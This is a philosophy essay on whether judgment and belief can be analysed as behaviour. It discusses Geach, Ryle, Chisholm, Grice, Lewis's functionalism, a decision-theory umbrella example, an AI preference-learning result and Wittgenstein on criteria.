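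A more promising suggestion is that all the behaviour has to do with rain. Ryle had something like this in mind when he said that the phrase "thin ice" would come into the description of everything his skater does. But rain comes into the description of Ruth fetching a bucket only because she wants it *to catch the rain*. If she wanted it for washing the floor, her movements could be exactly the same. Her purpose connects the bucket with the rain, and "purpose" is a mental term.

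The behaviour might also have a common cause inside Ruth, such as a brain state that leads her to fetch the bucket and would lead her to place the bet. Geach's examples don't rule this out, and many philosophers who reject behaviourism accept something like it. If they are right, something non-mental may unite the expressions of a judgment. But this doesn't help the behaviourist, because a brain state is not behaviour. The argument depends only on the narrower claim that nothing *in the behaviour* unites the expressions, unless we describe the behaviour in mental terms.

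Even this narrower claim is unproven, because it rests on the failure of the suggestions made so far. Someone may yet find a common feature, but the examples give a reason to doubt it. Whatever action a behaviourist picks as typical of expecting rain, we can imagine a want that would lead a person who expects rain to do the opposite.

A behaviourist might instead deny that an analysis must say what the expressions of a judgment have in common. Many ordinary words apply to things with no single shared feature. Board games, football and patience are all games, although it is hard to find anything that only they share. Perhaps the expressions of a judgment are connected in the same loose way. This may be true, but logical behaviourists set out to translate statements about someone's mind into non-mental terms, and a loose family of cases with no rule for extending it does not provide a translation.

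An analysis consisting of an endless list of behaviours, such as fetching a bucket in some circumstances, taking off one's hat in others, or placing a bet, could in principle cover every case. But it could not be what people understand by "Ruth concluded that it would rain", because people learn the phrase from a few examples and then apply it correctly to cases they have never met. Most readers of Geach's book had probably never thought of standing hatless in a market as a way of expecting rain, yet they understood the example at once, so they must have been relying on something other than the list.

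The argument therefore gives strong support to the irreducibility claim.

### Paying five pounds

It doesn't follow that the judgment is something over and above all the behaviour, or that two people could behave alike in every possible situation and still judge differently. An example from outside the mind shows why.

Suppose Ruth owes her brother five pounds. She can hand him a banknote or a pile of coins, write a cheque, tap at her phone, or agree to forget five pounds that he owes her. Described only as movements of matter, these actions share nothing that distinguishes them from everything that isn't a payment of five pounds, so nobody could define "paying five pounds" in the vocabulary of physics. Jerry Fodor made a similar point in 1974, when he used the variety of forms that money takes to argue that economics does not reduce to physics.

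Yet the physical facts, including those about the bank's computers, the history of the currency and the brains of the people involved, together seem to settle whether Ruth has paid. Two worlds could not be physically identical if she had paid her brother in one and still owed him the money in the other. Philosophers say that one set of facts "supervenes" on another when the first cannot differ without some difference in the second.

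Judgment might be related to behaviour in the same way. Even if we can't define "Ruth judged that it would rain" in terms of behaviour, it may be impossible for someone to behave exactly as she does, and as she would in other circumstances, without having made the same judgment. The argument from variety gives no reason to deny this, because it is only about definitions.

However, the example doesn't show that behaviour does determine judgment. Whether Ruth has paid depends on far more than the movement of her hand, since the same piece of paper could change hands as a loan, a present or a prop in a play. Similarly, what she judged might depend on her brain and her past as well as on everything she would do. Both those who think behaviour is enough and those who think it isn't need a further argument.

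### Concepts as abilities

In place of the behaviourist analysis, Geach held the traditional view that to make a judgment is to exercise concepts. He took a concept to be a mental ability. Ruth exercises at least two concepts when she judges that it will rain this afternoon, and she could use her concept of rain again tomorrow to judge that the rain has stopped.

According to Geach, anyone who knows how to use the word "rain" in some language has the concept of rain. But he doesn't think every concept requires language. Someone who has lost speech through brain damage but can still play chess surely has the concepts the game requires. It is much harder to say what someone could do, other than use words, to show a grasp of "the day after tomorrow".

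Geach sees no reason to attribute concepts in this sense to animals. Psychologists sometimes say that a dog has the concept of a triangle if it has learned to respond to triangles in a particular way. Geach thinks this is so different from what people do with language that there is no advantage in using the same word for both. His position is partly a decision about how to use the word "concept", and it leaves open what, if anything, the dog takes to be the case when it sees a triangle.

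The same view of concepts underlies his rejection of abstractionism. If the concept of red is an ability to make judgments about red things, then a child can't acquire it merely by staring at red patches while an adult says "red". The child must also learn to judge that a box has nothing red in it, when there is no red patch to stare at.

Geach never denied that people have dispositions. He objected to Ryle's use of them, and he himself explained concepts as abilities, which are lasting conditions of much the same sort. Ruth has the concept of rain while she is asleep, but Geach held that her using it on a particular morning is a further event. The ability he describes is also an ability *to judge*. Nobody could say what that ability was without already mentioning judgment, so it doesn't help a behaviourist explain judgment.

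McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, rejects the view that concepts are abilities. He argues that a concept is a mental representation of something, and that having one typically enables a person to think with it. He points out that a person can know what a word means without being able to speak, even silently. Geach could answer that illness may prevent someone from exercising an ability without destroying it, as a pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play. That leaves the question of what remains in the person meanwhile, and McGinn's mental representation is one possible answer. Geach's argument against Ryle doesn't depend on who is right, since a mental representation is not a pattern of behaviour either.

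### Saying in one's heart

Geach explains judging by comparing it with saying. His model is a line from the Psalms, "The fool hath said in his heart, There is no God." We learn what it is for someone to say something aloud, then extend the idea to what people say "in their hearts". We can report Ruth's judgment in the same way, using quoted words, as "She said in her heart, 'It will rain.'"

This gives Geach a reply to Ryle's chief worry about hidden mental events, that nobody could ever have taught or checked words for them. If we build the concept of judging on the concept of saying, we learn it from something everyone can hear, but it doesn't follow that a judgment must itself be audible. Place complains that Geach offers only a return to the traditional dualism of mind and body in place of Ryle's theory. That seems unfair, because in the same book Geach also rejects the idea of an "inner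 sense" with which we observe our own minds, and denies that "I think, therefore I am" proves that each of us is aware of an immaterial self.

Geach insists that people can take the comparison between judging and saying too far. He thought the medieval philosopher William of Ockham did this by supposing that we think in an inner language closely modelled on speech. *False Judgment* takes up Geach's warning and gives several ways the comparison fails. People can state what they believe to be false, but they can't judge it to be true. They also make far more judgments than they put into words, for example when reading a page of music.

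Frankfort, in *A new argument for 'Thinking-as-Speaking'*, believes that thinking and speaking are sometimes more closely connected than Geach allowed. On his view, thinking a thought and saying something to oneself can be the same event, because the thought isn't complete in the mind until the person produces the words. This resembles Ryle's claim that to say something and mean it is already to think it. It fits cases where people discover what they think by trying to put it into words. But Frankfort makes the claim only for some thoughts, and a driver who sees brake lights ahead can judge that the traffic is stopping without putting this into words.

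### Why a judgment has no parts in time

The comparison of judgment with speech fails most clearly in how the two relate to time. "The pack of cards is on the table" takes a second or two to say, and the speaker reaches "pack" before "table". William James, the American psychologist, held that the corresponding thought lasts as long as the sentence and passes through phases in which different words are prominent in turn. Geach found this absurd, because a thought occurs only when all the parts of its content are present together. This thought is about both the pack and the table, so someone who has got only as far as the pack hasn't yet thought that the pack is anywhere.

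The content of the thought has parts, but Geach argues that they are not stages. A judgment about a long war need not be a long judgment. He also noticed that we can't sensibly say how long someone was thinking a particular thought. A mental picture might stay before someone's mind for as long as a beetle takes to crawl across a table, but he says it would be nonsense to claim that someone was thinking *that the cards are on the table* for that long. Lewis Carroll's White Knight "was thinking of a plan" for some time only in the sense that he had one thought after another.

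Soteriou, in *Content and the Stream of Consciousness*, points out that the first part of this argument isn't enough by itself. If we can infer nothing about stages in time from the structure of a thought's content, we can't infer that there are no stages. He fills the gap by asking what it would be to have half finished judging something. A builder who stops halfway has built part of a house. If something interrupted Ruth before she had judged that it would rain, she might already have looked at the cloud and weighed the evidence, but those steps come before the judgment and aren't part of it. Soteriou concludes that judging is an instantaneous change, the acquisition of a belief. This closely resembles Ryle's own comparison between reaching a conclusion and winning a race. Soteriou's account leaves out judgments that only reaffirm a belief, but Ball's proposal that a judgment activates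 a belief would cover those, and the activation could be just as sudden.

According to *On the Processuality of Thought*, Geach also held that we cannot, even in principle, give individual judgments a position in physical time. We can say that a man had a certain series of thoughts over half an hour by the clock, but we can't find any stretch of physical events exactly simultaneous with one of them. This seems to conflict with his statement that judgments have a place in a series of events. He can avoid a contradiction if he means only that judgments come before and after one another and that we can place them within rough limits, as when we say that Ruth made hers after she saw the cloud and before the telephone rang.

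Still, a judgment's lack of duration is no reason to deny that it happens at an exact time. A runner's victory has no duration, but it happens at the moment she crosses the line, which a clock can record. Some conclusions may come too gradually to have a precise moment, as Ryle allowed for his detective, but Geach's claim is about all judgments.

He also inferred that James was wrong to speak of a "stream" of thought, because separate thoughts that don't pass gradually into one another can't flow. *Cognitive Phenomenology* (2015) accepts his description of thoughts but rejects the inference. Separate thoughts might occur within a continuous flow of experience, just as the whole numbers are separate but lie on the continuous line of real numbers. Michael Tye and Briggs Wright later used an argument inspired by Geach's to conclude that conceptual thought is not part of experience. Siewert,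 in *On needing time to think*, replies that the considerations that seem to support their main premises undermine their other assumptions. None of this affects the more modest claim that a judgment doesn't have a first half and a second half.

That claim shows that Ruth's judgment is not her saying "It will rain", aloud or silently, or her walking to the umbrella stand, since each of those has a beginning and an end. But a behaviourist could accept the claim and say that to make a judgment is to *become* disposed to behave in certain ways. A thing can acquire a disposition in an instant, so the judgment's lack of duration would be no objection. The behaviourist would then have to say, without using mental terms, which disposition Ruth had acquired, and would face the argument from variety again.

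## Does it help to add the agent's wants and other beliefs to the analysis?

The corrupt gardener and Dr Johnson mislead an observer only because she doesn't know what they want. An obvious repair, then, is to put the agent's wants into the analysis. Instead of listing what people do when they expect rain, the behaviourist can offer a rule:

Ruth believes that it will rain if and only if she is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her wants if it rained.

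Adding the agent's wants and other beliefs improves the analysis. Standing bareheaded in the market would satisfy Johnson's wish for penance if it rained, so he now counts as judging that it is raining, as the people under umbrellas do. The addition also gives behaviourists a reply to the argument from variety. Fetching a bucket, leaving the car unwashed and betting against the cricket match belong together because each would serve Ruth's purposes if it rained, and the same is true of actions that nobody has thought of yet.

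The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed a definition of this kind in 1946. He called a person's wants "springs of action" and suggested that, when a proposition becomes relevant, someone who believes it will act in ways that tend to satisfy those wants if it is true but not if it is false.

If the behaviourist adds the agent's wants to the analysis, he has to explain wanting through behaviour as well, and he can't fully explain either judgment or wanting without the other.

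### How the mental terms come back

Suppose that Ruth has an old raincoat that leaks, but she thinks it is waterproof. She expects rain, wants to stay dry and puts on the coat. Wearing it wouldn't satisfy that want if it rained, so the rule wrongly implies that she doesn't expect rain. Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), made the same objection to Braithwaite using the example of people who have gone over Niagara Falls. They wished to survive and correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, but going over the falls was unlikely to keep them alive.

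The natural correction is to say that Ruth is disposed to act in ways that *she believes* would satisfy her wants if it rained. This gives the right answer about the raincoat, but it defines belief in terms of what she believes.

Paul Grice, in *Method in Philosophical Psychology (From the Banal to the Bizarre)* (1974), showed that the same problem arises if we start from wanting. We might say that Ruth wants to stay dry if she is disposed to do things that will keep her dry. Because of the leaky raincoat, we have to change this to things that she *believes* will keep her dry. Even then, Ruth may want to stay dry and still run out into a downpour because a child has fallen over in the road. So we have to add that there is nothing she *wants* more, and the analyses of believing and wanting then each use both terms.

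Some wants are hard for a behaviourist to analyse even before beliefs are considered. Schlosser gives the example of someone who intends to move to another town but hasn't thought about how. This person isn't disposed to produce any particular kind of behaviour, and has no belief about means to add to the analysis. A behaviourist might reply that the person is disposed to start making plans. But planning is a mental activity, and we would recognise these plans as the relevant ones only because they are plans *for moving*.

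Chisholm thought behaviourists had their best chance with expectation. If a dog has learned that a bell comes before food, perhaps the bell puts it into a bodily state that food will reinforce and the absence of food will upset. Behaviourists could then define expecting something as being in a state that its occurrence would fulfil or its non-occurrence would disrupt, and try to analyse belief in terms of such states.

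Chisholm tested the idea on a man named Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Jones might meet her but take her for someone else, and feel no fulfilment. He might meet a stranger, take her for his aunt, and be content. If he thinks the railway station is the bus terminal, meeting his aunt there may surprise him. And if he doesn't care about his aunt, or something more pressing comes up, he may not react at all. We can deal with each case by adding a condition about what Jones perceives, believes, looks for or wants, but these are the terms the analysis was meant to explain. Chisholm allowed that the simple expectations of infants and animals might escape this difficulty.

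Relying on speech doesn't seem to avoid the problem, because we need to mention a person's beliefs to explain what their words mean. If we could explain this in non-mental terms, we might read off their beliefs from the sentences they accept. Chisholm examined a proposal by Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, for finding out what a speaker means by a word. Roughly, a German speaker called Karl means *dog* by "Hund" if dogs are the things to which he is willing to apply it. But one evening Karl sees a fox, takes it for a dog and answers yes to the question "Hund?", so on this proposal the fox satisfies the meaning of his word. Counting only what he says more often than not doesn't solve the problem. If that was the only fox Karl ever saw, and he didn't call it "Fuchs", we would have to conclude that foxes aren't what he means by "Fuchs". We want to say that Karl applies "Hund" to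 things he *believes* to be dogs, but then we can't use meaning to define belief. Carnap later conceded that meaning should be defined in terms of belief.

All these failures follow a pattern, but this does not prove that every definition must fail. Chisholm claimed only that, until someone produces a successful one, there is some justification for thinking that we need a special vocabulary to describe the mind.

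### Place's reply from Ohm's law

Place thought that critics had exaggerated the importance of the fact that beliefs and wants produce behaviour only together. Ohm's law gives the current through a wire as the voltage between its ends divided by its resistance. Nobody can predict the current from the voltage or the resistance alone, but that gives us no reason to doubt that both are real properties with real effects. Place saw no more reason to doubt that beliefs and wants are dispositions to behave.

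He is right about prediction. Expecting rain could still be a disposition even though it leads to no particular action by itself. But circularity is a problem about definition, and the comparison helps with that only if we can measure a belief without already knowing the want, as we can measure a voltage without knowing the resistance.

Physicists who had only an ammeter, which measures current, could not work out voltage or resistance from its readings. A reading of 2 amps would fit 12 volts across 6 ohms and 24 volts across 12 ohms equally well. But real physicists can also use one kind of voltmeter that works by the pull between two electrically charged plates, with almost no current flowing, and they can work out the resistance of a copper wire from its length, thickness and temperature.

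Psychologists have something like an independent measure of a few simple wants. They can make a rat hungry by withholding food and use the hours since it last ate to measure its hunger, without knowing what it expects the lever to do. This works because nearly all rats that haven't eaten want to eat. But a person with an upset stomach can go all day without food and not want any, so the number of hours is a useful sign of the want but can't be what "wants food" means.

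Some actions might reveal a want without the help of a belief. McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, accepts that taking an umbrella requires both a want and a belief, but he denies that every action does. Someone who wants to flex a finger just flexes it, without any belief about the best way to do so. If that is correct, an observer who sees the finger move can infer the want directly. But she learns only that the person wanted to move a finger, whereas to interpret someone's taking an umbrella, she would need to know whether that person minds getting wet. She must also rule out a mere twitch, which she can't do from the movement alone.

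### Anna, Ben and the umbrella

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, lets us state the difficulty exactly. It represents how strongly a person believes something as a probability between 0 and 1, and how much they like or dislike an outcome as a number called its utility. We find an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

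Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella:

| | Probability of rain | Rain, no umbrella | Rain, umbrella | Dry, no umbrella | Dry, umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | −10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ben | 0.8 | −2.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −4 |

Anna thinks that it probably won't rain, but she hates getting soaked. Ben thinks that it probably will, but a soaking bothers him less, and what he really dislikes is carrying an umbrella around on a dry day. Their expected utilities are:

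- Anna with an umbrella: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1
- Anna without one: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2
- Ben with an umbrella: 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1
- Ben without one: 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.2 × 0 = −2

So both take an umbrella and prefer taking it by the same margin. If giving rain a probability of 0.8 counts as believing that it will rain, and giving it 0.2 doesn't, then Ben believes that it will rain and Anna doesn't.

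We could never learn much from one choice, so we might offer Anna and Ben bets. Suppose each can choose a small prize if it rains or the same prize if it stays dry. Anna thinks dry weather is four times as likely as rain, so she will bet on dry weather. Ben thinks rain is four times as likely as dry weather, but he may make the same bet. Compared with Anna, he cares a quarter as much about what happens to him in the rain and four times as much about what happens to him in dry weather. If this is also true of prizes, the prize is worth sixteen times as much to him on a dry day as on a wet one, which outweighs the four-to-one odds of rain. For the same reason, if we pay them for accurate forecasts and they care only about the payment, they will announce the same probability of rain.

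This works for any number of possible situations and actions. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that Anna gives to a state of the world *s*, such as rain, and let *u*(*x*) be the utility that she gives to an outcome *x*. Now pick any other set of probabilities *q*, provided that *q* gives zero to exactly the states to which *p* gives zero. Define a new set of utilities, which may depend on the state as well as on the outcome:

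*v*(*s*, *x*) = *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*) / *q*(*s*)

To calculate an expected utility from *q* and *v*, we multiply *v*(*s*, *x*) by *q*(*s*). The *q*(*s*) cancels, leaving *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*). Every action therefore has the same expected utility as it had under *p* and *u*, so an agent with the new probabilities and utilities will make all the same choices. Ben's numbers come from this formula. As in the electrical comparison, we can measure only the product of two quantities, which here are the probability and utility behind an agent's choices.

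Watching how Anna and Ben respond to news will not tell them apart if they agree about how strongly each piece of news points to rain. They will go on making the same choices however much news they hear. Suppose they hear a forecast that both regard as four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Anna's probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and Ben's rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. Anna's expected utility is now −5 without an umbrella and −1 with one. Ben's is about −2.35 without and −0.47 with, which is the same ratio of five to one, so both take an umbrella.

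The result is about choices, and Ben and Anna might differ in other behaviour. For example, Ben might look more startled than Anna if the afternoon is dry. But people are also startled by things that matter a great deal to them, so an observer can't infer Ben's probability from his face without assuming something about what he cares about. Chisholm faced the same problem with Jones, who may show no surprise at failing to meet an aunt he isn't interested in.

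### The assumption that the weather doesn't matter

A standard way to rule Ben out is to assume that the worth of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Anna's utilities satisfy this assumption because they depend only on what happens to her. Being soaked is worth −10, being dry with an umbrella in her hand is worth −1, and being dry without one is worth 0. Ben's utilities violate it, because he gives −0.25 to being dry with an umbrella when it is raining and −4 when it isn't. Leonard Savage made an assumption of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and used it to show that a sufficiently rich set of consistent choices fixes a person's probabilities uniquely.

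Behaviour can't justify the assumption, because Anna and Ben behave alike. If we apply it to Ben, we will wrongly conclude that he gives rain a probability of 0.2. Ben isn't odd, either, since plenty of people feel slightly foolish with an umbrella in the sunshine.

The economist Robert Aumann raised a more serious case in a letter to Savage in 1971. A man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation. He would rather have a bet that pays if she survives than one that pays if she dies, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because he will have little use for the money if she dies. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his choice of bet and ignored this would think him more confident of her survival than he is.

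One could reply that carrying an umbrella in the rain and carrying one in the sun are different experiences, so we should list them as different outcomes and give each a single utility. That is a reasonable description of Ben, but it makes the assumption useless for finding out what he believes. The method compares what people will do for *the same* outcome in different states, and if each outcome includes the weather, it can occur in only one kind of weather.

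In everyday life we can infer people's beliefs from their behaviour well enough because we know roughly what they care about. We have bodies like theirs, we have been caught in the rain ourselves, and we know that most people's dislike of carrying umbrellas doesn't vary sixteenfold with the weather. This is good evidence about Ruth, but it goes beyond a record of her choices, because it depends on expecting creatures built and brought up as we were to have wants like ours.

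### When the agent may not be rational

We might also prefer Anna's probability because it fits the facts. If it has rained on one in five mornings like this one, 0.2 is a sensible estimate and 0.8 isn't. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough, rely on assumptions like this. But Ben might be a pessimist about the weather. Real people often believe things that their evidence doesn't support and choose things that aren't good for them by their own standards, so an observer has to work out how rational they are as well as what they think and want.

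In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour doesn't settle this either. They were interested in programs that learn what people want by observing them. They describe a person by a "policy", which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They then try to split the policy into a "reward function", which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which represents how the person turns those wants into actions, including any irrational habits. A split fits the policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly the behaviour the policy specifies.

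The trouble is that we can fit any wants to an agent's behaviour by choosing a suitable planner, the process that leads from wants to actions. Suppose Ruth takes an umbrella on cloudy mornings. We can say that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. We can also say that she is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option by her own standards, and that she hates doing what she does. Or we can say that she wants nothing at all and has a planner that simply makes her pick up an umbrella when it is cloudy.

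These descriptions are silly, and scientists usually rule out silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for one of the silly splits needs to be only slightly longer than the shortest program for any split that fits. Once a program specifies Ruth's policy, adding "and she wants to do exactly this" takes just a few more lines. A believable description contains more information than the policy does, because it includes a person's real wants and particular weaknesses, so it will probably need a longer program.

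The theorem does not rule out that a better measure of simplicity, or some further assumption, would pick out the sensible description. People do understand one another, and Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by assumptions we share about what counts as reasonable. They proved that these assumptions must come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour and a general preference for simple theories. Their result is directly about wants and rationality, but it also makes beliefs harder to infer, because we need to know someone's wants to get from their actions to their beliefs. In one way it is also more powerful than Geach's examples, because a policy covers everything Ruth would do, not just a list of typical actions.

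### Defining belief and want together

Grice responded to the circle by no longer defining mental terms one at a time. He suggested treating "belief" and "want" like the theoretical terms of a science, and explaining them by their place in a set of laws that connects them with each other and with behaviour. David Lewis had worked out a precise way to do this in 1972, using a device that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey invented for scientific theories in the 1920s.

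The method begins with writing down the whole theory. It should contain whatever everybody knows about how mental states arise and what they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* offers as one such law that if a person desires something, and believes that something else would bring it about, then other things being equal they will desire that as well. The full theory would be enormous, but a toy version with three laws is enough to show the procedure:

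1. Seeing dark cloud tends to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. Having recently been soaked tends to cause the want to stay dry.
3. The belief that it will rain and the want to stay dry together tend to cause people to pick up umbrellas.

Next we replace each mental term with a variable, using the same variable for the same term throughout. "The belief that it will rain" becomes *x* and "the want to stay dry" becomes *y*. Then we claim that something plays each role: there are inner states *x* and *y* such that seeing dark cloud tends to cause *x*, having recently been soaked tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause people to pick up umbrellas. Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory. The last step is the definition:

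Ruth believes that it will rain if and only if there are inner states *x* and *y* that are related in these ways, and Ruth is in *x*.

We get a definition of wanting to stay dry by changing the ending to "and Ruth is in *y*".

Lewis compared this to a detective who tells the guests in a country house that three people, X, Y and Z, planned the murder. X once went into business with the victim, Y and Z met in a bar last week, Y set the bomb, and so on. The guests understand what he says about X, although he describes X partly through Y and Z, and them partly through X, because he introduces all three at once. The definition of belief avoids the circle in the same way. It describes the state that causes umbrella-taking *along with another state*, and it identifies that other state by its causes and effects, without calling it a want.

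A full version of the theory would have to describe inputs and outputs in non-mental terms, so "seeing" and "pick up" need further work. It would also have to include the right laws. Grice imagined a law of optimism, on which the more people want something to be true, the more likely they are to believe it. Even if psychologists confirmed this law, it doesn't seem to be part of what "belief" means. The laws must also allow for exceptions, as "other things being equal" does in the encyclopedia's example, because people sometimes absent-mindedly leave their umbrellas at home.

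The variables can also be used in two ways, which Grice illustrated with a deliberately silly theory of pain whose only law is that anyone in a certain state hollers. We could claim that exactly one state has this effect and name it "pain". It would then be a fact that people in pain holler, but one that could have been otherwise. Or we could define being in pain as being in *some* state that makes anyone in it holler, which would make it true by definition that people in pain holler. Grice preferred the definition, partly because he doubted that there is one kind of brain state for each kind of judgment. He thought two members of the same species might well develop different physical systems that serve the same function.

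### Why this is no longer behaviourism

The Ramsey-Lewis method removes the circularity, but it commits behaviourists to inner states, which most of them would not want to accept. The definition begins "there are inner states", and it is true of Ruth only if she really has a state that dark cloud tends to cause and that works together with a separate state to send her to the umbrella stand. This is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other inner states. Geach could accept the whole definition and keep his objection to Ryle, because the definition doesn't describe the belief as a pattern of behaviour.

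Schlosser disagrees. He argues that behaviourists can use the same Ramsey sentences as long as the variables stand for the physical bases of dispositions to behave, such as whatever in Ruth's brain makes her ready to take an umbrella. On his view, behaviourists must avoid treating these inner states as *representations* of rain or of staying dry. He still rejects behaviourism, because he thinks it can't account for abstract goals, like moving to another town, or for silent speech.

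Schlosser may be right that a behaviourist can mention inner states without contradiction, but his version still makes what Ruth believes depend on how she works inside. The definition would not apply to a machine that took an umbrella whenever she would but had a single mechanism in place of the two states, however closely the rest of its behaviour matched hers. Logical behaviourists wanted statements about belief to be statements about what people do and would do, and Schlosser's repaired definition does not achieve this.

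The change matters for Anna and Ben. A behaviourist has to find the difference between them in what they would do, but they make all the same choices. A functionalist can look for it in what causes those choices. Perhaps Anna's response to clouds and forecasts comes from a weak state and her response to past soakings from a strong one, while the reverse is true of Ben. Nobody could discover this by watching which of them picks up an umbrella.

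## What did Wittgenstein think behaviour tells us about thinking?

Behaviourists and functionalists disagree about where to look for the difference between Anna and Ben. From Wittgenstein's point of view, both assume that "believe" stands for something and disagree only about what. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, he tried instead to describe how we use such words. He came to think that behaviour is more than a sign we have found to accompany thinking, though thinking does not consist in behaviour.

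Wittgenstein spends much of the book arguing with an imaginary objector, whose remarks he usually puts in quotation marks. Readers can easily mistake the objector's views for Wittgenstein's own.

### "A behaviourist in disguise"

In section 304 the objector asks Wittgenstein to admit that pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it. He replies, "What greater difference could there be?" The objector complains that Wittgenstein still keeps concluding that the sensation is nothing. Wittgenstein denies this and says that the sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either!"

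An example from a few pages earlier helps explain this. Suppose that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and each person can see only into their own. The boxes might all contain different things, or some might be empty, and people could still use the word "beetle" to talk to one another. So the word in their language can't be the name of the thing in the box. "Pain" would be in the same position if it got its meaning by naming a private object that each of us finds only in ourselves. The sensation would then be irrelevant to our talk about pain, which is absurd. Wittgenstein therefore rejects this theory of what the word means, without denying that pain exists.

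He treats remembering the same way in sections 305 and 306. If Ruth suddenly remembers the washing and the objector insists that an inner process took place in her, Wittgenstein sees no reason to deny it, since that would mean denying that she remembered. But he thinks "the mental process of remembering took place in her" means only "she remembered", so it doesn't explain her remembering, even though it sounds like the start of an explanation.

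The objector then asks whether Wittgenstein is a behaviourist in disguise, who thinks that everything except behaviour is a fiction. Wittgenstein answers in section 307 that if he speaks of a fiction, it is a "grammatical" one. He uses "grammar" to mean the rules for using words. The fiction is the idea that "remember" must name a process, as "digest" does, but one that is harder to see.

In section 308, Wittgenstein explains how he thinks the dispute over behaviourism arises. We begin by calling thinking a process or a state and leave its nature for later. But we already have an idea of what it is to get to know a process better, and it comes from processes like digestion. When thinking doesn't fit that idea, one philosopher imagines a process in some unexplored medium and another denies that there is any process at all. Wittgenstein compares the first step to the decisive move in a conjuring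 trick, which the audience thought innocent. If he is right, Descartes and the behaviourists both went wrong at that step.

Geach's physicist might object that scientists often leave the question of a thing's nature for later, as they did with magnetised iron. Wittgenstein's best reply comes in section 376, where two people silently recite the alphabet. The same thing may happen in both their throats, or in both their brains, but nobody taught us the phrase "say it to yourself" by pointing to a throat or a brain. This is a good reason to deny that the phrase *means* a process in the brain, but not a reason for scientists to stop investigating what happens there.

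In the second section of *Mental Acts*, Geach argues that Wittgenstein never meant to deny that mental acts occur, although some readers thought he did. On Geach's reading, Wittgenstein accepted that "pain" refers to an experience that may be quite private, and denied only that people could give the word its sense by attending to their own experience, where nobody could check what they were doing. This reading fits Wittgenstein's remarks on pain and remembering well. Geach means so little by "mental act" that a storyteller reports one by saying that St Peter remembered a prophecy, and Wittgenstein did not object to such reports.

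### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein writes in section 580 that an "inner process" needs outward criteria. In section 354 he uses the weather to explain how a criterion differs from a symptom. We learn from experience that it rains when the barometer falls, and we might be tempted to say the same about feeling wet and cold and seeing drops come down. Both signs can mislead, since a barometer may be faulty and a neighbour may have turned on a sprinkler.

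But the barometer and the drops are connected with rain in different ways. Someone could know what rain is without ever having heard of a barometer, so a falling barometer is a symptom of rain. The look and feel of a downpour are criteria, because anyone who stood in one and couldn't see what it had to do with rain wouldn't know what the word meant. They can mislead us, but Wittgenstein says that even then the false appearance is one *of rain* because of a definition, not because of something we discovered.

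Wittgenstein holds that what people say and do is a criterion, in this sense, of what they think. If Ruth silently says "rain" to herself, our criterion for this is what she tells us and the rest of her behaviour. We also say that someone talks to themselves only if they can talk in the ordinary way, which is why we don't say it of a parrot or a gramophone.

The comparison with fever was limited because nobody can check for Ruth's judgments separately, the way doctors can check for microbes. If her remarks were only symptoms of her judgments, we would seem to need such a check. Wittgenstein answers that we never needed one, because treating what people say as showing what they think is part of knowing what "think" means.

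Still, someone can meet a criterion for a judgment without having made it. Suppose Ruth doesn't believe it will stay dry, but tells her brother it will so that he will come on the picnic. She says just what someone who believed it would say. Her words are good grounds for thinking that she believes it, but philosophers call such grounds "defeasible" because further evidence can undermine them. An umbrella hidden in the picnic basket might be such evidence.

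Pretence also has requirements of its own. Wittgenstein remarks in the *Philosophical Investigations* that people have to learn to lie, and that a dog can't simulate pain. A trainer might teach the dog to howl on certain occasions as if it were hurt, but the "right surroundings" for pretence would still be missing. He presumably means things like knowing what others will conclude from a howl and wanting them to conclude it.

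Wittgenstein thought that a sign could belong to the meaning of a word and still fail sometimes, but that it could not always fail. People sometimes disobey orders, but if nobody had ever obeyed one, the concept of an order would have lost its purpose. In the same way, words for thinking would have no use if what people said had never had anything to do with what they thought. Like Ryle's argument about faked remorse, this supports our general practice of relying on such signs but guarantees nothing about a particular speaker.

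The philosopher John Searle thinks that the appeal to criteria repeats the behaviourists' mistake in a subtler form. He accuses the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who follow Wittgenstein here, of confusing the rules for using mental words with the facts that those words describe. In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries replies that pain-behaviour can't be the pain on their view, because they say that an animal may have either without the other. This answers the charge of behaviourism but not all of Searle's complaint, because we can know when we are entitled to say that Ruth is in pain without knowing what her pain is.

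### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

G. E. Moore, whom Wittgenstein succeeded as professor at Cambridge, noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Researchers have since tried sentences of this kind on language models. The situation Moore's sentence describes is possible, however. If Ruth is in a room without windows, it may be raining without her believing it. Her brother can say so, and tomorrow Ruth can say, "It was raining, but I didn't believe it." The sentence is absurd only when she says it about herself in the present tense.

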